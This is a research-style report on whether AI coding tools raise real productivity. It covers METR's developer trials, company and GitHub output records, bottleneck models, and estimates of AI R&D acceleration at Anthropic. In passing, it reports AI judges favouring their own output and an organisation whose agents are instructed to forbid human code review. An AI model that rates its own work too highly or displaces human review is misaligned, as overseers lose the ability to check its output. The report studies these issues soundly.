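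The AI judges may be unreliable. The Center for AI Safety's AI judge rated newer models' freelance projects far too highly. Hong found that models prefer their own output to better human work, so a model trained on a similar model's verdicts might learn to produce more of what it already produces.

Still, the Center for AI Safety's judge ranked the models almost correctly, and a correct ranking is enough for training. So how much rubric rewards can narrow the gap on messy work depends on whether judges can also rank one model's attempts, which may differ only subtly.

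Rubrics are also harder to write for new experiments. A designer can list in advance nearly everything that matters in a routine chart. A rubric for a new experiment can require the report to identify the most important finding, but the judge has to work out what that finding is. GPT-6 Astra's report on the missing answers did name an important finding, and a judge that made the same mistake would have marked the item as met.

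## The randomized trials of experienced developers

Epoch AI had models do its staff's tasks without human help. Programmers more often work with AI, choosing what to delegate and checking the results, so the practical question for them is how much faster they finish. A randomized trial is the most direct way to measure this uplift, because researchers randomly choose who may use AI, or on which tasks.

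In a randomized trial METR ran in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues, who report the result in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), regard it as some evidence that AI is less capable in practice than benchmarks suggest. The strength of this evidence depends on why the developers were slower.

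### How the 2025 trial worked

The 16 developers all contributed regularly to large open-source projects. The average project was about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. METR paid them $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real issues they wanted to resolve, breaking up any that would take more than two hours. One issue concerned a function in the JavaScript library stdlib-js that splits text into sentences. Given "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!", the function counted the extra exclamation marks as separate sentences. The developer predicted the fix would take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. A simulated coin flip then came up "no AI" for this task, and the developer finished in 24 minutes.

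Developers defined the tasks before a coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one, so they could not save the easy ones for AI. This order also meant that AI could not appear to raise output just by leading people to split one job into several. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. When AI was not allowed, they could still use search engines.

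Developers submitted each finished change to the project, where another developer usually reviewed it. They reported their own working time, including any spent on changes the reviewer asked for. The reported time therefore included the work needed to meet the project's standards, whereas a benchmark only checks whether the code passes its tests.

Self-reported times can be wrong, so METR also had developers record their screens. On the recorded tasks, the slowdown was 25% measured by recording length and 24% by the developers' own reports. Developers also mostly followed the rules, using AI in only 3 of the 54 labelled recordings where it was barred.

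The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Becker and colleagues estimated the effect with the equation

log T = α + βA + δ log F + ε,

where T is the time a task took, A is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is the remaining variation. The percentage change in time is e^β − 1, so a β of about 0.174 means 19% more time.

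The forecast F corrects for chance differences in difficulty between the AI-allowed tasks and the others. On average, developers had expected the AI-allowed tasks to take 116 minutes without AI and the others 106. A simple comparison of average times gives a slowdown of 34%, but part of that is because the AI-allowed tasks were slightly harder.

The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. It widens somewhat when the calculation also allows for chance in which developers were selected. The trial is therefore strong evidence against a large speedup for these developers, but weaker evidence that AI slowed them down at all.

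### Developers who thought AI had helped

Before tasks were randomly assigned, the developers forecast on average that AI would cut their time by 24%. After the study, they believed it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts were further off. The 34 economists predicted a 39% reduction and the 54 machine-learning experts predicted 38%, although METR had described the projects to them and offered to pay for accurate forecasts.

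*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) points out that the tasks took about 56% longer than the developers had expected. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, they expected to take 76 minutes with it but took 119.

The developers were wrong mainly about AI's average effect on how long their tasks took. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, so they usually knew which tasks would be long. They also had some idea of where AI would be useful. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they forecast savings of a third or more, and the slowdown was largest where they forecast the least benefit.

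Developers may have thought AI saved them time because working with it felt easier. Some described it as less effort, though others noticed no difference. After the study, 69% kept using Cursor, which suggests they got something out of it besides speed. Whatever the cause, developers' impressions are poor evidence that AI saved them time, which is a problem for surveys that ask about productivity.

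### Where the extra time went

METR labelled 143 hours of screen recordings. Of these, 84 hours, covering 74 tasks, were good enough to analyse. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers, checking the AI's work and doing nothing visible on screen.

Becker and colleagues then examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found support for five.

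| Explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Developers expected too much of AI | They forecast savings, still believed in them afterwards, and may have kept using AI when it did not help |
| They knew the projects very well | AI slowed them more on kinds of task they had done before |
| The projects were large and complex | Developers reported that AI made stray edits in big files and failed at large reorganisations |
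| AI's output was unreliable | They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its work |
| AI lacked unwritten knowledge | It did not know, for instance, that an odd-looking line had to stay because of old data |

These are suggestions rather than firm findings, because METR had too few tasks to test each explanation separately.

The evidence on ten other explanations was mixed or missing. The most debated is that the developers were not skilled enough with the tools, since only 44% had used Cursor before. Those with prior experience were slowed about as much as those without, and nobody clearly improved during the first 50 hours of use. The one developer with more than 50 hours worked faster with AI. But a second developer later told METR that he had over 100 hours of experience before the study, and AI had slowed him down. With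 both included, the estimated effect for highly experienced users is roughly zero.

METR also could not tell whether AI had led developers to do more than the task required. Developers wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when AI was allowed, but this difference could be due to chance. Those who thought AI had expanded their tasks were slowed less than the others, the opposite of what one would expect if extra work had caused the slowdown.

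The evidence was against the remaining six explanations for the slowdown, which include old models, an unfamiliar editor, rule-breaking and the choice of statistical method. The developers did most of their work with models that were among the best available, so outdated AI cannot explain the slowdown.

### The Copilot trial of 2022

An earlier trial found a large benefit from a much weaker model. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) tested GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. They recruited 95 professional programmers on Upwork in May and June 2022 and randomly gave 45 of them access to Copilot.

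All the programmers had to write the same toy web server, which reads a request as text and returns the right reply but does not handle network traffic. They started from a skeleton of the code and could see the 12 tests that their program had to pass. The clock stopped when it passed them all, and pay rose with speed, from $20 for over 150 minutes to $160 for under 30 minutes.

Thirty-five people in each group finished the exercise and the survey. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and those without took 161, a reduction of 56% (confidence interval 21% to 89%). Less experienced programmers appeared to benefit more. The participants overall underestimated the benefit, guessing that Copilot improved productivity by 35%, so people do not always exaggerate how much AI helps them.

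The exercise had complete instructions and a visible automated grader, and it required no knowledge of an existing project. Becker and colleagues add that the model had probably seen many similar programs in training. The contrast with METR's trial therefore fits the idea that AI is more useful on tasks that suit a benchmark.

But the people and the incentives differed too. Peng and colleagues paid for speed, while METR paid by the hour. Peng's programmers averaged six years' experience and were starting something new, while METR's were experts on the code they were changing. Nobody reviewed the toy servers that Peng's programmers wrote. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference in results came from the messiness of the task.

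*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar pattern in a larger set of 14 studies of programmers' productivity. The paper reports each result as Hedges' g, the difference between working with and without AI divided by the typical variation between observations. The average g was 0.73 in laboratory studies, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and only the laboratory figure differed significantly from zero. If results follow a bell curve, a g of 0.73 means the average programmer with AI does better than about 77% of programmers without it.

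Maier and colleagues also found that the combined estimate stayed about the same as they added studies from 2022 to 2025, even though the models improved greatly. This is weak evidence of a trend gap, because a running average that includes all the early studies is slow to show a recent change. It can also stay flat if later studies use harder tasks or more realistic settings. Repeating one trial with newer models would be more informative.

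Some field trials have found larger effects. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines randomized trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, covering 4,867 developers. Those using an AI coding assistant completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10 percentage points, and less experienced developers gained more. The developers were doing their real work, but the researchers did not fix the list of tasks beforehand, so some of the increase could come from dividing the same work into smaller tasks.

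### The follow-up, from August 2025

METR began a second trial in August 2025, described in Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. In it, 57 developers worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. Ten of them came from the first trial, and the other 47 worked on a wider range of projects, including smaller and younger ones. By then many programmers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a whole task.

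| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither of the later estimates is clearly different from zero. But if the early-2025 estimate and the later one for returning developers were independent, they would differ by about 2.3 standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance alone. This calculation is rough because the ten developers who returned may not be typical of the original 16.

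METR thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it bases this largely on conversations with developers. It calls its own data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

### Tasks that never reached the coin flip

The main problem was that more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their tasks without AI, as the trial required. One developer from the first trial wanted to help but was torn because "I really like using AI!" METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to accept the restriction.

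Developers who did take part could choose which tasks to submit, and 30% to 50% of them told METR they held some back because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

A hypothetical list of ten tasks shows how much the choice of tasks can matter. Suppose eight take two hours with or without AI, and two take 20 hours without AI and two hours with it. AI reduces the total from 56 hours to 20. If the developer submits only the eight, the trial will show that AI has no effect. Random assignment can't correct for this, because it applies only to the tasks submitted.

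A field study uses real work, but its sample of that work can still be biased. In this study, participants left out the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, which biased the sample against AI. Benchmarks tend to be biased in AI's favor, because their builders leave out messy work, which AI does less well.

The withheld tasks probably did have above-average savings, though perhaps not a tenfold difference. Developers in the first trial badly overestimated how much AI would help overall, but they were fairly good at telling which tasks it would help with more. METR considers its estimates likely to be a lower bound.

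An outside analysis suggests how large the bias could be. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates from METR's data that AI saved 6% of the time overall, with a saving of 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour and 5% on the others. The developer who gained most saved about 25%. TFD then assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and that these resembled the best cases in the data, which raised the overall saving to 20%. This was a deliberately generous guess, since no analysis of the submitted tasks can show what happened on the rest. If AI saved more time on the missing tasks than in even the best observed cases, the true saving could be above 20%.

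In the later trial, selection continued after tasks were randomly assigned, because some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they could not use AI. One finished none of the tasks that barred AI. If developers gave up on the hardest tasks, the remaining ones would make working without AI look faster than it was. The first trial had much less of this problem. Its developers left unfinished seven tasks that barred AI and six that allowed it, and dropped another 24 for reasons that METR found unrelated to AI.

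Task times had also become harder to measure. A developer might start an agent on one task and work on another while waiting, which made it unclear how to divide the hours between them. And some developers produced different work when they had AI, such as more tests or documentation. Comparing times misses any extra value in that work.

The 2025 trial also used selected tasks, but the effect of that selection is harder to interpret. METR asked for tasks of two hours or less, so one developer described his as ordinary work but "sampled from the small end". Short issues are probably better defined than the rest of a developer's work, which should favour AI, but they may also be the ones an expert can do quickly without AI. The trial also left out reviewing other people's code and discussing designs, which are part of a maintainer's job.

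METR is considering several other designs. Shorter, better-paid experiments might persuade people to submit all their tasks. Assigning each person to use AI for all tasks or none would remove the reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more enthusiasts might then refuse to join. Giving everyone fixed tasks would also solve the problem, but the researchers would then have to choose the tasks, as benchmark builders do.

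### Newer trials

Researchers have completed several trials since, though none repeats METR's comparison with experts working on their own projects. The registration for *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* describes a trial that Stanford researchers ran in July and August 2026 at a large IT services firm based in India. Employees did set programming tasks in two blocks of three and a half hours, so the design is closer to the Copilot trial than to METR's.

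Other trials measured programmers' understanding as well as their speed. In a trial by Anthropic, reported in PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity*, 52 software engineers used a Python library that was new to them. Those with AI finished only slightly faster and scored 50% on a quiz about the library afterwards, compared with 67% for those without it.

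In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a variation of tic-tac-toe as a website. Some used an agent that edited their code, while the rest used a chatbot that gave only short, general snippets, so they had to write the program themselves. The researchers provided this chatbot rather than banning AI because participants in such studies often break the ban. Students with the agent finished faster and more accurately but understood their own code much less well.

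All the students then added features to their websites without the agent. Those who had used it to build the first version did only slightly better, apparently because they started from better code. Among students whose first versions were equally accurate, those who had used the agent did worse. A trial that ended with the first website would have found the agent's benefit but missed this later disadvantage.

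A trial outside software engineering, published in December, also found different effects on early and finished work. For *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), Anthropic recruited social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents and gave Claude Code to 400 of them, chosen at random. Over the next six months, this group started 14% more empirical projects than a control group but produced no more papers.

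Six months may be too short for a new project to become a paper. The control group could also use AI, and many did. For data cleaning, 25% of the control group used AI, compared with 34% of those given Claude Code. The trial therefore measures the effect of offering people a tool, which is smaller than the effect of using it if most people would have done the same without the offer. Anthropic recruited people who had not adopted agents, which left out enthusiasts. METR's trial left them out too, for a different reason.

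### What a slowdown says about benchmark scores

Unlike benchmarks, which test a model working alone, these trials measure how developers perform when they have the option of using one. The result depends on what the developers could do without AI and how much work using it takes. AI can therefore slow developers down even if its benchmark score is accurate.

Suppose a developer always tries AI first and does the task by hand if the AI fails. The GDPval formula, M + R + (1 − w)H, also gives the average time in this case if M includes the time spent writing instructions. AI then saves time only if its success rate w is greater than (M + R)/H, the time spent using AI and checking its output divided by the time the developer would need alone.

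Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on the same issues. A hypothetical task might take a newcomer to the project 120 minutes and a maintainer 20. The AI succeeds half the time for both, and using it takes 15 minutes.

| | Newcomer | Maintainer |
|---|---|---|
| Time without AI | 120 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Instructing, waiting and checking | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
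| Average time redoing failures | 60 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Total with AI | 75 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Change | 38% less | 25% more |

The AI is equally capable in both columns. It helps the newcomer and slows the maintainer down because the maintainer was already much faster without it. A newcomer might take longer than 15 minutes to check the code, but would still save a quarter of the time if checking took 30 minutes.

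METR found that AI slowed developers more on familiar kinds of work, which fits this explanation. If this is the main explanation, the trial provides little evidence about whether benchmarks overstate what AI can do, and more about whom AI helps.

Other findings from the trial bear on the level gap. All the developers reported having to modify AI's code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. This agrees with METR's later finding that maintainers rejected much of the code that passed a benchmark's tests. AI also did worse in large projects and when it lacked unwritten knowledge, which most benchmark tasks do not require. But the trial cannot show how much of the 19% slowdown came from these weaknesses rather than from the developers' own speed or their habit of using AI when it did not help.

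Becker (2025), in *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, suggests another reason why a capable model might not save time. When AI can do one part of a job but not the next, and the next part requires knowing how the first was done, the developer may have to reconstruct what the AI did before continuing. It can then be quicker to do both parts by hand. The students who struggled to extend their agent's code had this kind of problem. A benchmark that scores each task separately would give the model full credit for the part it finished.

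A speedup would not prove the benchmark scores right either, because AI can save time on a task even if it could not finish the whole task alone. One developer in the 2025 trial was working for the first time with Git hooks, small programs that run automatically when someone saves a change to a project. He thought the task would have taken three more hours without AI. Another learned from Cursor that his project already had a function he needed.

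The trials are no better at revealing a trend gap. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5, the time horizon METR measured rose from 59 minutes to 137. Over roughly the same period, METR's estimate of how AI affected developers' task times went from 19% more time to 18% less among those who returned for the later study. The two measures need not grow at the same rate, because a model's time horizon can double many times but a developer can't save more than 100% of the time a task takes.

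In the example above, raising the AI's success rate from 50% to 90% turns the maintainer's 25% slowdown into a 15% time saving. Raising it to 100% increases the saving to only 25%, because instructing the AI and checking its work still take 15 minutes. Uplift can therefore level off while the model keeps improving.

It could also rise again suddenly. Becker suggests that developers might need AI to be right 95% to 99% of the time before they could accept its work without much checking. If ten of the maintainer's 15 minutes are spent checking, a model that reliable would cut a 20-minute task to little more than five. The 95% to 99% figure is a guess, and so far checking has become a bigger burden in at least some workplaces. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found that code reviews took longer after companies adopted AI agents.

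## Output records from companies and the software industry

Randomized trials time people on tasks that take a few hours, while records from companies and app stores show what people finish over months. Two studies from 2026 use these records to test whether AI's skill at coding leads to more finished software. One follows a company whose developers doubled their output of code changes. In the other, which covers more than 100,000 developers, the gains shrink at every step between writing code and publishing a program.

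### One company's order to double output

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized business software company told its developers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The company measured productivity by merged pull requests per engineer and set no limit on spending on AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

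The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. To estimate how much of this was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use it, then adjusted for the change among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. For example, if a developer went from 20 pull requests a month to 30 after adopting AI, while those coworkers went from 20 to 22, the estimated effect of AI would be a 36% rise (1.5 / 1.1 = 1.36).

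By this method, AI raised output by a factor of about 1.46. Output rose only about 12% immediately after developers adopted AI, and the rest of that gain came as they used it more. The remaining growth reached all developers at once in early 2026, so the method can't show whether AI caused it. He and his colleagues therefore estimate that AI raised output by a factor of between 1.5 and 2.09. Even the lower figure is uncertain, because developers weren't randomly assigned to use AI, and two stricter methods gave smaller effects.

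The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. They worked about one extra day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise, so there was no sudden drop in quality. This is a coarse check, since a program can have many faults that nobody fixes by reversing a whole change.

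The gain was about 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but in older ones it was only 12% and not statistically significant. This fits METR's finding that AI slowed experts down in large, mature projects. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not be the only reason for the difference.

Keeping up with reviews became harder. The company's pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviewers took over much of the work. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that StrongDM's instructions to its agents forbid human code review.

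### From lines of code to published software

A merged pull request is only part of a product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured output at six stages, from lines of code to releases (packaged versions of a program that people can install). They combined public GitHub records with Microsoft's data on who used its AI tools.

The researchers matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer who had been active on the same date a year earlier. Current non-users would have been a poor comparison because some probably used AI privately. The table shows the change in output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Supervised agents work alongside the developer. The last column adds the effects of autocomplete, supervised agents and agents that work alone.

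| Output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | All tools combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | about +1,630% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +290% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +109% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | +30% |

The study's headline comparison is between a 180% rise in commits and a 30% rise in releases. This slightly exaggerates the difference, because only the commit figure includes agents that work alone. Without those agents, commits still rise by about 145%.

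People may adopt a tool just as they start a busy period, which would make the tool look more useful than it is. To check this, Demirer and colleagues looked at developers who adopted Docker, a popular non-AI tool. Months later, these developers' commits were still up 23%, a much smaller increase than with AI agents. The release figure is less certain because, among supervised agents, releases rose 29% for Claude Code's adopters but hardly at all for adopters of GitHub's agent or OpenAI's Codex.

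App stores show a similar pattern. About 100,000 new iPhone apps appeared in April 2026, up from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before agents became common. The number of new Chrome extensions and Android apps also rose, though less sharply. But the total use of each month's new apps in their first three months did not rise. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

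Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether many of the new apps are poor or people have no time for more apps, even good ones. Their data also leave out software that companies build for their own use, which depends less on finding an audience.

### The bottleneck calculation

Output can grow much less than coding speed even if AI is as good at coding as benchmarks suggest. If coding takes a share s of a project and AI makes it k times as fast, the whole project becomes

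1 / (1 − s + s/k)

times as fast. Suppose coding takes 30% of the project. Doubling its speed cuts the total time to 85% of what it was, which makes the project about 18% faster (1 / 0.85 = 1.18). If coding took no time at all, the other 70% would remain, and the project would be only 43% faster.

AI can also add work elsewhere. If review takes up another 15% of the project's time and AI-written code makes the review take 20% longer, doubling coding speed makes the project 14% faster instead of 18%.

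By the same formula, output would rise 30% if coding were 46% of the work and became twice as fast, or if coding were 23% of the work and became instant. Release counts are therefore weak evidence of AI's ability, and small gains in finished output are compatible with both accurate and inflated benchmarks.

Demirer and colleagues use a more flexible model, in which extra output from one stage can partly make up for a shortage of human effort at the next. If output at one stage grows by a factor A, output at the next grows by

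[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ is the weight on the earlier stage's output, and σ measures how easily that output can replace human effort. The autocomplete data are best fit by θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which gives ρ = −3. The low σ means that more code is of little use without more human effort.

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, so the model predicts 54% more files, close to the actual 51%. Applying the formula to each later stage gives 9% more releases, and the actual increase was 10%. With these values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9.5%. Supervised agents raised releases by 20%, so if the model is right, they must also help with later stages, such as preparing pull requests.

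The good fit doesn't prove that there is a bottleneck, because the model has two adjustable values and only five results to match, and it assumes that human effort causes all the shrinkage. The figures could look the same if many of the extra lines were padding.

### Self-reports and transcripts

Other estimates of AI's benefit are larger but less reliable. In a 2026 METR survey, engineers and researchers reported an average gain of around two times. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in March, 130 of the company's research staff gave a median estimate of four times as much output with its Mythos Preview model as without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

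Developers in METR's first trial believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down, so these survey answers need independent support. METR (2026) raised this problem in its review of an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff, and also criticised the small sample and Anthropic's framing of the questions. It concluded that the results provided little evidence about risk.

Researchers can use transcripts of work with an AI agent to estimate speedup without relying on people's memory. METR examined 5,305 transcripts that seven of its technical staff had produced with Claude Code in January 2026. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work, and METR divided this by the time the person had spent. METR measured the person's time by counting the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message. The ratio ranged from about 1.5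 for one person to 13 for another.

The person with the largest saving usually had more than two agents running at once. METR's trials mostly timed one task at a time, so they could miss this kind of benefit.

But METR regards the figures as a soft upper bound on the true gain. The AI model's time estimates tended to be higher than people's, and METR had only 34 human estimates to check them against. The transcripts also leave out work that people did without AI. Someone who works four times as fast for half the day and at normal speed for the rest gets only 2.5 times as much done overall.

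People also use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. In a sample of eight pull requests from one employee, such work made up about 47% of the estimated time all eight would have taken without AI. If a tool takes ten minutes to make with AI and would have taken five hours by hand, AI makes the work 30 times faster. The tool may still have little value, since nobody thought it was worth five hours of work.

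### Eight times as much code at Anthropic

Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. By May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged. The eightfold increase comes from records rather than opinions, but Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it counts lines of code without regard to quality.

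The new code includes work that people would not otherwise have done. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but the company had not considered them worth four years of an engineer's time.

Thomas Kwa of METR, who led its time-horizon paper, argues that eight times as much code still implies that researchers get more than twice as much done. His simplest model is

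U = M^β,

where U is the growth in a researcher's total output, M is the growth in code and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If M is 8 and β is one half, U is about 2.83. This assumes that AI gives no help with anything except code.

That is more than the bottleneck formula allows. If half the work is coding and the other half stays the same, even instant coding can only double the output. In Kwa's model, code can partly replace other work. For example, a researcher who can build an experiment in minutes might run five instead of thinking carefully about which one to run.

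Kwa gets similar answers when he varies how easily code can replace other work, because people would not produce so much code unless it was either very easy to produce or very useful. But if code could barely replace other work, AI would have to speed up coding enormously to explain the eightfold rise. With the σ of 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues found, Kwa's equations imply that AI makes coding about 270 times as fast. He considers anything above 23 times implausible.

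The two models divide the work differently, so their values can differ. Anthropic's researchers may also be better able to use extra code than the average GitHub developer. If neither of these explains the difference, the most likely explanation is that much of the new code is worth less than the old.

Kwa takes that possibility seriously. METR's 2025 trial produced a central estimate that AI led developers to write 1.83 times as many lines per task. Kwa's estimate falls to between 1.84 and 2.08 when he allows for this and for AI helping less with important code. His overall guess is around 2.5, though he notes that some of his colleagues disagree. One reader of his post replied that they could now test more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before.

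Progress in AI also depends on computing power, so models don't necessarily improve as fast as researchers' output grows. Under one formula that Kwa cites, multiplying research output by 2.83 would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.77.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

An AI company's finished work includes its models, so one could also measure how fast they improve. METR staff did this at Anthropic between August and October 2026, using internal data and about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

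According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's main measurement put Anthropic's recent progress at 1.9 times its former pace (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

If METR is right, AI's skill at coding and experiments is producing a real result, because training a better model is a long and complicated project. But the measurement comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which can't show whether models are improving equally fast at work that benchmarks leave out. If they aren't, the acceleration could widen the trend gap.

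The estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look too fast, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. In the second case, the index would underrate Anthropic's models relative to competitors' models.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation.

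At Anthropic, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks staff gave it rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. That would be hard to explain if AI were improving only on well-defined tasks. But another Claude model judged whether the sessions succeeded, and staff may have changed which tasks they gave Claude as the models improved.

### Telling inflated scores from bottlenecks

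Low output could mean that benchmarks exaggerate AI's ability, that other work delays projects, or that people have been slow to adopt AI. These explanations predict different results at the stages before release.

| Observation | If scores are inflated | If other work is the bottleneck | If adoption is slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens to AI-written changes | Reviewers send them back or undo them later | They are sound but wait for review | There are few of them |
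| Adding reviewers and testers | Finds more faults but finishes little more work | Finishes much more work | Changes little |
| People who already use AI heavily | Produce little more usable code | Produce more usable code but few more releases | Publish much more |
| A better-scoring model arrives | Usable code hardly increases | Usable code increases more than releases | Gains appear as people switch to it |

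On the first row, He and colleagues' evidence favours a bottleneck. The company merged AI-written changes as often as others, and they needed no more rounds of revision, though they took about 22% longer from start to finish. The similar merge and revision rates don't show that AI's own work was good enough, because developers had presumably checked and repaired the code before submitting it, and the reviewers had also become less thorough.

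The company partly ran the experiment in the second row when it gave much of the reviewing to AI. Output rose and reversals did not become more common, as one would expect if review had been delaying work. But the company made the change for everyone at about the same time, so there is no comparison group of developers.

Slow adoption can't fully explain the gap between code and releases, because everyone in Demirer and colleagues' treated group had adopted AI. It may explain why gains are smaller across the economy. In He and colleagues' study, the heaviest users roughly tripled their output while light users gained nothing, though this may be because the most productive developers used AI more.

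The studies disagree about the last row, which matters most for the trend gap. Demirer and colleagues found that early adopters of Claude Code made many more commits after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. In the other study, He and colleagues found no extra gain for AI users after that release or two others. Their test was weak because few developers still worked without AI, and better AI reviewers could have helped everyone at once. Neither study shows whether a higher benchmark score leads to more releases.

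Bottlenecks are a good explanation for why so much extra code leads to so few extra releases. The evidence that benchmark scores aren't inflated is much weaker, and bottlenecks and inflated scores can both be real. METR's maintainers rejected about half of the AI patches that had passed a benchmark's tests, after adjusting for how often they rejected human work. If developers have to find and repair such patches, the flaws that the tests missed add to the review bottleneck.

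A company could distinguish between the two explanations by assigning extra reviewers to randomly chosen teams and recording what the reviewers do. If they mostly approve sound code that had been waiting, the problem is a shortage of reviewers. If they mostly repair code that had passed its tests, the tests overstate what AI can do.
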